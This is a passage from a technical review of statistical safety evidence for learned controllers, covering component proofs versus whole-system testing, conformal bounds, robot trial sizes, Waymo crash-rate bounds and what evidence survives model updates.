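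Eight hours with this proof gave a bound of 94.59%, compared with 91.55% for what Vin and colleagues describe as naive testing of the system as a whole. Both have 99.8% confidence. But the printed safety argument in their appendix shows that the naive figure is not a count of failures of the whole car. It comes from two other numbers:

- The distance reading stays within 0.1 m of the truth throughout a run with a probability of at least 92.55%. The researchers tested this in simulation.
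- Full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%. The researchers assumed this.

The addition rule combines these into 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%. This is the component approach with a simple perception test, in which a run fails if the reading is 20 cm off at any moment, even if the car is never in danger. The assumed braking figure also caps both bounds at 99%, however long the tests run.

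A true whole-system test would count the runs in which the car came within 5 m of the car ahead. The paper does not report that count for the braking car. In the naive test, 220 of 3,594 runs broke the 0.1 m limit. If the car had stayed more than 5 m back in all 3,594 runs, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be 99.83% at the same confidence. If it had come within 5 m in 150 of them, the bound would be about 94.8%, still slightly better than the result with the proof. The drone example is the fairer comparison because its test is based on failures of the whole system.

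The braking results also contain an inconsistency. With the proof, the researchers simulated only the scenes outside it, about 66% of the total, and the reading broke the limit in 5.4% of the counted runs. If the proof is right, the reading never breaks the limit in the other scenes, so a plain test of all scenes should find violations in about

0.66 × 5.4% = 3.6%

of runs. The naive test found them in 6.1%, or 220 runs where about 128 would be expected. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The simulated sensors may have broken their own specifications in the proved scenes, which would make the better bound invalid. Alternatively, the two tests may have drawn different mixes of scenes. The 6.1% is close to the rate for the unproved scenes alone.

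A valid proof narrows the statistical margin but doesn't change the underlying failure rate. If a naive test had found violations in 3.6% of its 3,594 runs, its result for the whole car would have been about 94.4%. The proof improves on that by only 0.2 points. The other 2.8 points come from the unexplained difference in violation rates.

### Small stand-ins for an image controller

Both ScenicProver examples have a measured distance that the engineer can compare with the true distance. Some learned controllers turn a camera image directly into a steering or braking command, with no distance reading in between. For these, *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023), from the same group as the Mountain Car study, trains small networks to imitate the large image-based controller, but gives them the system's true position and speed instead of an image. A verifier can compute reachable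 sets for the small networks, which have two layers of 20 neurons each.

The researchers then use conformal prediction to bound how far the real controller departs from its stand-in. They try two versions:

- The *path* version runs both controllers from the same start and records the largest distance between the two paths. It widens the stand-in's reachable sets by the conformal limit on that distance.
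- The *action* version records the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. It lets the stand-in's command vary by that much at every step and computes the reachable sets again.

They tested the method on three simulated systems: a pendulum that the controller must hold near upright, the Mountain Car, and a cart that balances a pole. The baseline used conformal prediction on runs of the image controller alone, with the same data. They simulated 60 runs for each small region of starting states, so the limit for a 95% target is the third-largest of the 60 differences.

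Ruchkin and Geng, in *Bridging Dimensions*, a poster on the same work, report that the method's F1 score is 5 to 20 percentage points higher than that of a purely data-driven approach. This score does not measure a failure probability or the amount of data needed. The researchers divided the starting states into thousands of small cells and simulated ten runs from each. They called a cell truly safe if all ten reached the goal. Each method then declared every cell either safe or not. F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates:

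- the share of truly safe cells that the method declared safe
- the share of cells declared safe that were truly safe

All the methods in the table scored at least 97.9% on the second rate, so differences in F1 mostly come from the first.

| System | Data only | Path version | Action version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, safe cells found | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Pendulum, F1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
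| Mountain Car, safe cells found | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Mountain Car, F1 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Cart and pole, safe cells found | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| Cart and pole, F1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The 5 to 20 points apply to the path version. The action version did worse than the baseline on two of the three systems, by about 22 points on each. Its reachable sets must allow for the largest command error in the worst direction at every step, and these errors build up over a run. The path version measures only their combined effect on the system's position, but each measurement takes a complete run of the real controller.

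A tester could use those runs directly, without stand-in networks. If all 60 runs from a region reach the goal, the failure probability for random starts in that region is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence. That is a single bound for the whole region, whereas the verifier computes a separate reachable set for each small cell. It can therefore show which parts of a region are safe, which the F1 score rewards.

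Ten runs per cell are weak evidence for the label "truly safe". A cell with ten successes could still have a failure probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The label "unsafe" is reliable because it means the controller failed in at least one run from the cell.

The paper's theorem is also too strong. It states that, with a probability of at least 95%, the widened sets contain every path that the image controller can take from the starting region. Conformal prediction supports this guarantee only for one new path from a random start. Suppose the real controller always departs too far from the stand-in on 3% of starts. A random path then stays within the limit 97% of the time, which meets the 95% guarantee, but the sets never contain all the paths. The experimental results are consistent with the weaker guarantee. On the Mountain Car, about 2% of the path version's safe verdicts were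 wrong, as were a few on the pendulum. If the theorem held as printed, even one wrong verdict would be rare. The later Mountain Car study correctly states its theorem for a single new run.

Geng and colleagues also tested the method with noise in the link between the system's state and its image. With the larger of two noise levels in their main results, the path version found 53% of the pendulum's safe cells instead of 79%, and 42% of the Mountain Car's instead of 72%. At least 97.5% of its safe verdicts were still right, so the noise mostly made the method more conservative.

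### Predicting how safely a run ends

The stand-in networks imitate a controller. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, imitate the outcome of a whole run instead. They predict its robustness value, which for the braking car could be the distance left when it stops. The method has four steps:

1. Draw settings such as starting distance and light level from a chosen distribution, simulate a run for each, and record its robustness.
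2. Fit a simple model, called a *surrogate*, that predicts robustness from the settings. The options are a quadratic formula, a neural network or a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Use separate runs and conformal prediction to find a limit d on the surrogate's error.
4. Search a region of settings for the lowest and highest predictions. If the lowest is above d, declare the region safe. If the highest is below −d, declare it unsafe. Otherwise, split the region and repeat.

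Suppose the surrogate for the braking car has an error limit of 0.4 m. If it predicts that the car stops at least 1 m from the obstacle for every setting in a region, the region counts as safe. If it predicts only 0.2 m for some settings, the region is undecided, even if the car never hit anything there. Counting collisions would give a bound for the same region without a surrogate, but it would ignore how far from the obstacle the car stopped. The surrogate is more useful for finding which settings are risky.

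Fan and colleagues correctly argue that, unlike statistical model checking, their method can give the desired level of guarantee with any number of runs, because fewer runs widen the interval without changing the stated probability. But for a 1% error rate, the interval is infinite with fewer than 99 separate runs. The method can also use fewer runs than a tester's 299 only because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average.

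The method also assumes that a run is completely determined by its settings, so any random sensor noise has to be one of them. For a camera, that could mean thousands of numbers. A surrogate that covers only distance and light cannot predict the effect of noise in individual pixels.

In a later journal article, the group compared its intervals with risk-aware verification, the family of methods that includes Cleaveland and colleagues' bounds on robustness. A risk bound is one number for the whole distribution of runs, such as the stopping distance that the car achieves in all but the worst 5%, while a surrogate gives an interval for each setting. An engineer needs the risk bound to decide whether to approve the car and the intervals to decide when it may drive. A risk bound can also use every run, whereas the surrogate needs some of them for fitting.

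### Exact analysis of a text-like model

The methods so far all treat the learned part as a black box, but some networks output their own probabilities. A language model, for example, generates one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses these probabilities to analyse each input exactly and samples only the inputs.

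The main example is a small network that plans how to manufacture a part. The input describes the part's shape, holes, tolerance and other features, and there are only 7,840 possible inputs. The output is a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. Each plan must start with one shape-giving operation, followed by any refining steps and then any finishing steps.

For each part, a program follows every branch of the network's output whose next token has a probability of at least 0.5%, and sends the remaining probability to a terminal "low probability" state. PRISM then uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability of a correctly ordered plan. This figure is a lower bound on the true probability, and adding all the probability in the branches that the program did not follow gives an upper bound. The researchers report the share of test inputs whose lower bound is above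 some threshold.

The network's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. Spieker and colleagues analysed each one without retraining it. The third column shows the share of test parts for which they could prove that the plan had at least a 90% chance of being correctly ordered.

| Training data | Test plans correct | Parts with a proven 90% chance of correct order |
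|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The second column counts only the network's most likely output, while the third concerns the outputs it might produce if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The figures in the third column are low because the analysis counts every unexplored branch as a possible error, so they do not show that the network orders operations badly. With 10% or more of the data, none of the branches that the program followed contained a wrongly ordered plan.

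The paper does not test the method against plain sampling, but its figures allow a rough comparison. The network trained on 15% of the data assigns an average of 90.7% of its probability to complete plans that the program followed. To support this figure with 95% confidence by sampling, a tester would need 31 valid plans in a row for the same part. The Markov chain has an average of 16 states and usually only one path, so building it takes about as much computation as generating one plan. Exact analysis therefore takes far less computation here, and an unlucky sample cannot make its result wrong.

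The exact method's advantage grows with the number of inputs. To show a 90% chance of correct order separately for each of the 4,312 test parts in the 30% case, a tester would need at least 29 plans per part, or about 125,000 in total. The exact method needs one analysis per part. Extending the result from the test parts to all parts still relies on ordinary sampling. With half or more of the data, every test part met the threshold. If the researchers chose the test parts at random, the smallest of these test sets, with 1,176 parts, supports the claim at 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of unseen parts would also meet it.

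Exact analysis is less useful for small failure probabilities. For the network trained on 70% of the data, the unexplored branches hold about 2.5% of the probability. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced this only to 1.9%, because the network spreads a little probability over many unlikely plans. The method therefore can't show that the network breaks the ordering rule less than 1.9% of the time. With sampling, if 2,995 plans drawn for one part are all correctly ordered, a tester can claim a failure rate below 0.1% for that part at 95% confidence.

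A language model also meets the independence condition, which is hard to justify for a camera. The program that draws the plans makes each draw independently, so if each random plan for a part is correctly ordered with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten is correctly ordered is exactly 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Spieker and colleagues use this for the weakest network, trained on 1% of the data. With settings that favour likely tokens, ten draws almost always include at least one correctly ordered plan. A checker can then select it, because the ordering rule is easy to test on a finished plan.

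Their second example is a much larger network, with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens, that writes chemical formulas as text. They analysed 200 short prompts and used an outside chemistry program to check whether each finished formula describes a possible molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each prompt took about nine minutes. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, finished formulas on the followed branches accounted for only 24.8% of the probability, and valid ones for 8.4%.

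The remaining probability, about three quarters, was in branches that the program cut off or rejected. Unless it rejected most of them as malformed, the true share of valid molecules could be anywhere from 8% to more than 80%. Building a chain of 13,150 states takes about as many network steps as sampling 650 formulas of 20 tokens each, and that sample would estimate the share to within about four percentage points at 95% confidence.

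## Physical trials and operating records

A simulator can run 299 episodes in a few hours, but on hardware somebody has to reset the scene after every run. If one approach of the braking car to a foam obstacle takes five minutes, including the drive back, the 299 clean approaches needed for a 1% claim take 25 hours, and the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% claim take about 250.

Trials of robot arms are usually much smaller. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that researchers commonly evaluate a robot's policy (the learned program that turns camera images into movements) with fewer than 50 runs. Even 50 runs without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 5.8%.

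### Fifty runs of a robot arm

Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They ran it 50 times in each of two changed scenes. The robot succeeded 4 times with another red object in view, and 38 times with other objects but no red ones. At 95% confidence, the success probability is at least 3.5% in the first scene and 64.1% in the second, so the failure probability could be as high as 35.9% even in the easier scene.

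Their bound is a little tighter than Clopper-Pearson, which usually gives more confidence than the user asked for because a count of successes is always a whole number. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence exactly 95%. For 4 successes in 50, Clopper-Pearson gives 2.8%, and the randomized bound falls between 2.8% and 4.0%, depending on the random number.

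The formula's use of a random draw makes it a poor choice for a safety claim. If all 50 runs succeed, it has a 5% chance of returning a success probability of exactly 100%, which 50 runs cannot justify. The method still meets its stated confidence, which allows it to be wrong 5% of the time. But two teams with the same results can publish different bounds, and a team that dislikes its bound may be tempted to draw again.

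The researchers also recoloured objects in five simulated tasks and measured the effect over 1,000 runs each. A lime-green can on a beige floor made one policy perform much worse, and so did a tan square in another task, but turning a cube blue did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they argue that people are bad at predicting which changes will hurt a policy. A tester therefore needs new runs for each changed setting.

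Physical runs also make it harder to keep episodes independent and identically distributed. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that continues while the sun sets, so that the later runs come from a different distribution than the earlier ones. They recommend writing down, before the first run, the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions.

### Stopping a comparison early

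Many hardware trials compare two policies to find which is better, and a sequential test can save a lot of work in these trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP. The tester sets the maximum number of trials, and a program computes in advance, for every possible pair of success counts, whether to stop or continue.

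The researchers ran all the planned trials on real robots, then worked out when STEP and two older sequential tests would have stopped. All comparisons used a 5% error rate.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per side | Trials needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 17–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7–14 |
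| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |

In the first two comparisons, more than half of the trials were unnecessary. In the last two, 100 trials per side were too few to reach a decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that, if the observed rates were the true ones, a decision would require allowing for about 500 trials per side.

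On the real robots, STEP and the two older tests stopped within a few trials of each other. In simulation, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials. In a cube-stacking task where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of runs, STEP needed 225 trials per policy and the better of the older tests needed 329.

These savings don't carry over to bounding the failure probability. A tester who stops after 23 trials may know that the new policy beats the old one, but even 23 successes in a row are consistent with a failure probability of 12%. Two policies that are both good enough for a safety claim also differ very little, so they are among the slowest to compare.

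### A few real runs and many simulated ones

Simulated runs are cheap but may be wrong about the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Their method, SureSim, works like this:

1. Draw many test situations, such as different objects for the robot to pick up.
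2. Simulate all of them.
3. Run the real robot on a random subset, so that each real result has a simulated partner.
4. Add the average difference between real and simulated results in these pairs to the average of all the simulated results.

For example, if the simulated robot scores 80% on average and the real one scores 5 points lower on the paired objects, the estimate is 75%. The method then computes a confidence interval that allows for error in both averages. The interval is still valid if the simulator is bad, but it is wider.

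Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for a successful grasp. In the first experiment, they paired 60 real objects with up to 700 simulated ones. This reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 with real trials alone to 0.160. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so matching this with real trials alone would take about 82 objects. The robot ran five times per object, so the simulator replaced roughly 110 of 410 real runs. Badithela and colleagues put the saving at over 25%.

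The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome for each object. In the first experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With a second policy, a general-purpose robot model called π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. When the researchers dropped one of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no saving. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the saving disappears at a correlation of 0.5. A tester can measure the correlation only by running the real robot, so it is hard to plan a smaller hardware trial.

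The proof also requires that all the situations come from one distribution. In the experiments, the paired objects were toys from the laboratory, and the additional ones were 3D models from a public library, filtered to resemble the toys. The researchers say no large collection of real objects with matching models exists yet.

SureSim estimates an average score, and it would help much less with rare failures. Suppose the braking car stops safely in 60 real approaches, in the 60 matching simulations, and in a million more simulations. The real car might still fail in a condition that the simulator gets wrong, so the tester cannot claim a failure probability below the 4.9% that the 60 real approaches support. To claim 0.1%, the tester still needs 2,995 real approaches, unless they assume something about the simulator's accuracy.

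Other researchers have used a method called control variates to combine simulations with recorded road data for self-driving cars. The method's intervals are not guaranteed to be valid when there are few real runs. When Badithela and colleagues tried it, the intervals tended to contain the true value less often as they added simulations.

### Driverless miles

A fleet in service collects episodes as it works. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how many miles a driverless fleet would need to prove itself. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes their best-known figure. To show at 95% confidence that the fleet causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US rate for human drivers at the time, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without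 a death. The calculation is the 3/p rule with miles in place of episodes:

3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show a self-driving car to be safe before its release.

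Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost driven that distance. Through June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 50 million of those came in the last three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half. But Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, so they are not evidence of what a company can show before release.

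The miles also include at least one death. An Arizona newspaper report, *Data*, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. With one fatal crash, the upper bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles; with none, it would be 1.10, almost exactly the RAND target. A tester could decide not to count a crash like this as a failure of the Waymo car, but would have to set that rule before looking at the crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

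Serious injuries are common enough to support a stronger claim. Waymo publishes crash rates per million miles for each area and a human benchmark for similar streets. The table's crash counts come from those rates, and its upper bounds are exact one-sided 95% bounds for rare events.

| Area | Million miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
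| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

Overall, the record supports a rate of at most one such crash per 35 million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and a 15% chance of none, so the clean record there is weak evidence of a lower crash rate.

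The count of three depends on police reports. Waymo includes a crash only if the report lists a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would raise the overall bound from 0.029 to 0.039. The bound also assumes that crashes are independent, but cars that run the same program can repeat the same mistake.

The fleet's apparent safety also depends on which events count as failures. Federal rules require Waymo to report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 such crashes in six months. Waymo estimates that about 41% of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that aggregate dashboards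 can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, has independently checked part of Waymo's record. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic adds that the miles were driven from 2021 to 2024 and that in Austin the Waymo cars crashed 4% more often than people did. The study supports Waymo's general claim, but it covers only a fifth of the miles and older software.

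### Which software the miles describe

More than one program drove the 271.3 million miles. The record appears to start in September 2020, judging by the name of a data file that Waymo (2025) published. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the company had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. More than half of the total therefore comes from the next nine months.

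If each version has its own crash rate, the pooled bound still holds for the average rate, weighted by the miles each version drove. A recent version may be much better or worse than this average. Waymo judges each release candidate before release under a separate safety framework, not by the mileage record, which it describes as a check after deployment.

Bounding the serious-injury crash rate of a single software version would take a lot of driving. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet covers about 16.7 million miles a month. If one version ran in every car for a month without a serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.18 per million miles, only just below the human benchmark of 0.21. Matching the pooled bound of 0.029 would take about 105 million miles without such a crash, or more than six months on the same version.

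The record also covers only the places and roads where the cars drove. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. A company claiming the same rate for Chicago in January would need new miles driven in those conditions or an argument that snow makes no difference.

### Measuring perception error on real data

Bounding perception error does not overcome the small size of hardware trials, because measuring that error in 50 runs supports no stronger claim than counting failures in 50 runs. Reusing one set of measurements for several systems can still save work.

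*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes a method for indoor navigation that allows this kind of reuse. A network draws a box around every obstacle it sees. For each calibration room, the engineer compares the network's boxes from a fixed set of positions with the true ones and finds how much to enlarge them to cover every obstacle from every position. Conformal prediction then sets an enlargement that is large enough in all but a chosen share of new rooms.

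Because the engineer takes the worst view in each room, the limit does not depend on the robot's route. Geng and colleagues needed data from the controller they planned to deploy, whereas the measurements in this method work for any planner that keeps to the fixed positions. However, the boxes must allow for bad views from places the robot would never visit, which may close off gaps it could safely use. The engineer needs at least 59 measured rooms for a limit that covers 95% of rooms at 95% confidence, and at least 299 to cover 99% of rooms at the same confidence.

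A correct bound on prediction error does not by itself make a robot safe. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which calibrates predictions of object motion by whole trajectories, states that its guarantee does not mean the robot has a feasible response. If a required prediction is missing, the method assumes the object could be anywhere on the floor, which is always true but leaves a moving robot with nowhere safe to go. The guarantee also covers only the chosen moments, so an object could leave its predicted region between them.

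*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) feeds calibrated obstacle regions to a controller designed to guarantee both safety and feasibility. The paper's coverage guarantee is calibration-conditional.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses H36M, a public set of recordings in which a motion-capture system supplied the true position of each joint. The researchers calibrated error bounds for a network's estimates of a person's joint positions, then passed the resulting regions to SaRA, a program that computes the space the person's body can reach. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than under the model in the safety standard ISO 13855, so a robot could work closer to people without stopping.

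The researchers also tested the complete system in simulation. They combined the recorded human movements with a recorded pick-and-place motion of the robot in 265 billion random placements. If every placement were an independent episode, a result with no failures would support a failure probability of about one in 90 billion. But the placements reuse the same recorded people and clothes, so they cannot reveal that the network misjudges a person in a long coat if nobody in the recordings wears one. The researchers also removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than the standard assumes, so the result does not apply to someone who lunges or falls at a higher speed.

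A calibrated detector can also limit false alarms without limiting missed failures, which are the errors that matter for a safety claim. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for two-armed robots that raises an alarm when a run looks unlike the normal runs used for calibration. Because the calibration data contain only normal runs, the conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. Measuring the share of failures that the monitor misses requires runs in which the robot fails.

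The same paper warns that worn parts, drifting sensors and new operators change the data over time, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in long-term use. It recommends recalibrating during deployment. A failure count from a new robot can become outdated for the same reasons, but an engineer can detect sensor drift by remeasuring the sensor's error, while a rise in a rare failure rate may take thousands of runs to detect.

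## What survives when a model is updated

When the maker of the braking car retrains its camera network, the braking proof remains valid and only the network's error limit needs new data. The count of whole-system tests has to start again from zero.

Other changes favour the component approach less. The table shows what each approach has to redo for the braking car.

| Change | Component approach redoes | Component approach keeps | Whole-system approach redoes |
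|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network retrained | Error limit | Program proof, brake test, reachable sets | The whole count |
| Control program changed | Program proof, reachable sets, usually the error limit | Brake test | The whole count |
| Brakes or tyres changed | Brake test, reachable sets; the error limit if the car moves differently before braking | Program proof | The whole count |
| Operating conditions changed | Error limit; the brake test if the road surface differs | Program proof; the reachable sets if the old limits still hold | The count for the new conditions |

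### Retraining the camera network

After retraining, the engineer can reuse the proof but needs as many fresh approaches as the tester to support a claim of the same strength. For example, claiming a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 approaches without a failure.

Reusing a proof after a model update can save a lot of time. In the Mountain Car study, the proof for seven regions took 256 hours, but its reachable sets hold only for the error limits used to compute them. If the researchers retrained the camera network and its accuracy stayed exactly the same, new calibration runs would still give each region a slightly different limit, higher than the old one about half the time. If the regions varied independently, all seven new limits would fit within the old ones less than 1% of the time. If any limit were higher, the proof would have to be run again.

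The engineer can instead keep the old limits and count how many new runs break them. In that study, about 4.8% of test runs broke a limit. If 72 of 1,500 new runs did so, the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence would be 5.8%, and the old reachable sets would support a claim of 94.2% instead of 95%. The braking car avoids this problem because its 2 m tolerance comes from the braking distance, not the data.

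### Replaying old drives

The tester has to start from zero only if they saved nothing but the count. Suppose a human drove the 299 approaches at a steady 10 m/s, and the car stored every image and laser distance. The engineer can run the new network on the stored images and measure its errors without any more driving. The tester can then use the new readings to count the approaches that would have ended in a collision.

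Replaying stored images fails for a car that slows gradually, because each reading affects where the car takes the next picture. Once the old and new networks give different readings, the stored images no longer match the ones the car would take with the new network.

The maker must also keep the stored approaches out of the training data. If the maker trains the new network on two approaches that the old one failed, the new network may pass them in replay only because it has memorised them.

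Even without such training, the data becomes weaker evidence each time the maker reuses it. Suppose the maker tries 20 versions on the same 299 approaches and releases the first that passes. If every version fails in 1% of approaches, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 20 corrects for this but raises the requirement to 597 clean approaches. The correction is valid only if the maker learns nothing from each replay except whether the version passed.

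### Why error data expire when the controller changes

If the maker leaves the camera network alone but installs a gentler control program that starts slowing the car 25 m from the obstacle, the old error limit may no longer hold. The car moves more slowly, so it takes more readings in the last few metres, and each one could be a large overestimate. Braking also tips the nose down, so the obstacle appears higher in the picture. The old approaches to the obstacle contain no such pictures, so their errors are not exchangeable with the new ones.

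The problem is worse when other people react to the car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) simulates a car driving past a pedestrian for five seconds. The car predicts that the pedestrian walks at a constant 0.5 m/s, but the simulated pedestrian also moves away from the car, at 0.1 m/s when it is 3 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. The learned part is a motion prediction rather than a camera reading, but the calibration works the same way. The error in each run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the car must stay at least 0.8 m plus the error limit from the predicted position.

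A cautious car keeps its distance, so the pedestrian hardly deviates and the measured errors are small. If the researchers then lower the error limit to match, the car passes closer, the pedestrian moves further aside, and the errors exceed the new limit.

Their method widens the limit before each update:

new limit = measured limit + β × (largest change in the car's commands)

Here β is the most that a change in the car's commands can shift the pedestrian's path, per unit of change. The new commands depend on the new limit, so the researchers bound the second term by κ times the change in the limit. If the measured limit q is below the current limit r, the smallest safe choice is

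new limit = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a second study, a drone flew among five others. The initial limit was 8 m, and the measured value was 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the next limit was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the limit was about 1.02 m.

The target in both studies was 90% coverage. In the pedestrian study, the widened limits kept coverage at the target and settled at about 0.78. Two rules that never recalibrated used limits of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to almost zero. Another rule recalibrated after every update but left out the widening term. Its coverage also fell to almost zero in the early rounds, then recovered as the car's plan stopped changing.

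In the drone study, no test run had a collision under any of the rules. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in a group whose members all behaved the same way, so a small change in one drone's route hardly affected them. Stale calibration data is therefore not always dangerous, but the old data alone is not enough to tell whether it is.

The method gives the new controller a guarantee before its first run, when a tester has no results to count. It does not reduce the amount of data, since each round of the pedestrian study used 1,000 new runs. The guarantee is only as good as the values used for β and κ, which describe how strongly other agents react. The proof that the limits converge requires κ to be below one third, so it does not cover the drone study, although the limits converged there anyway.

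An engineer can avoid this dependence on the controller by using a limit that covers the worst case over a whole region. The grid of parked-car pictures described earlier provides one, because it bounds the error at each distance whichever program brought the car there. The indoor-navigation method that takes the worst view in each room provides another. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need such a limit to start their method. They assume that the first limit is valid for the first controller, and suggest choosing one large enough for any permitted controller. These limits remain valid under any change of controller within their region, but they are wider than on-policy limits, so the proof is more likely to fail.

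### Changing the vehicle or the conditions

Suppose new tyres increase the car's stopping distance from 10 m to 11 m. The tolerance for camera errors shrinks to 13 − 11 − 1 = 1 m, which is less than the camera's error limit of 1.6 m. If the engineer raises the braking threshold to 14 m, the tolerance returns to 2 m. The car still drives at 10 m/s until it brakes, so the old camera data remain valid, and the engineer only has to test the brakes again and redo a short proof.

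A tester can reuse the old episodes after this change only if they saved the readings, not just the passes and failures, because they have to recalculate each outcome with the new threshold and stopping distance.

When the weather changes, more of the evidence from either approach stays valid if testers recorded the conditions. Suppose a tester runs 368 episodes on dry roads and 368 on wet ones without a failure. At 95% confidence, the failure probability is below 1% on both, and therefore on any mix of the two. If the tester had instead drawn all 736 episodes from a mix with 10% wet roads, about 74 would be wet. Those would support a bound no tighter than 4.0% on wet roads, so they would provide little evidence about a rainy city.

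If nobody recorded the conditions, the engineer can allow for a stated amount of shift. Suppose no event is more than 2 percentage points more likely under the new conditions than under the old ones. To keep the chance of exceeding the error limit at 5%, the engineer sets the limit so that the chance is 3% on the old data. With 99 approaches, the limit is then the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. The tester can make the same allowance by adding 2 points to the old bound, which turns 1% into 3%. Neither calculation can support a claim of a very small failure probability, such as 0.1%, because the 2-point allowance is already larger than that.

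### Does ScenicProver need to retest only what changed?

Vin and colleagues do not update a model to test their claim about changed components, but their published safety arguments show which evidence would survive an update.

If the researchers replaced the camera network in the braking example, they could keep all the proofs, which took a long time to write, along with the specifications for the radar, the laser and the brakes. They would only have to repeat the eight-hour simulation of the perception system.

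Replacing the throttle controller would be less simple. The braking proof would still hold, because it covers only the safety filter that overrides the throttle. But the tool tests the perception system by simulating complete runs with all the car's components, so the measured accuracy depends on how the old controller drove.

In this example the sensor errors probably depend only weakly on the controller, because the simulation derives them from the width of the car ahead, the weather and random noise. But the contract requires an accurate reading whenever the car is behind another one, so a controller that follows for longer gives the sensors more chances to fail. A real camera's errors would also depend on speed and viewing angle. Retesting only the changed component therefore requires an argument that the other components' errors don't depend on it, which the tool does not check.

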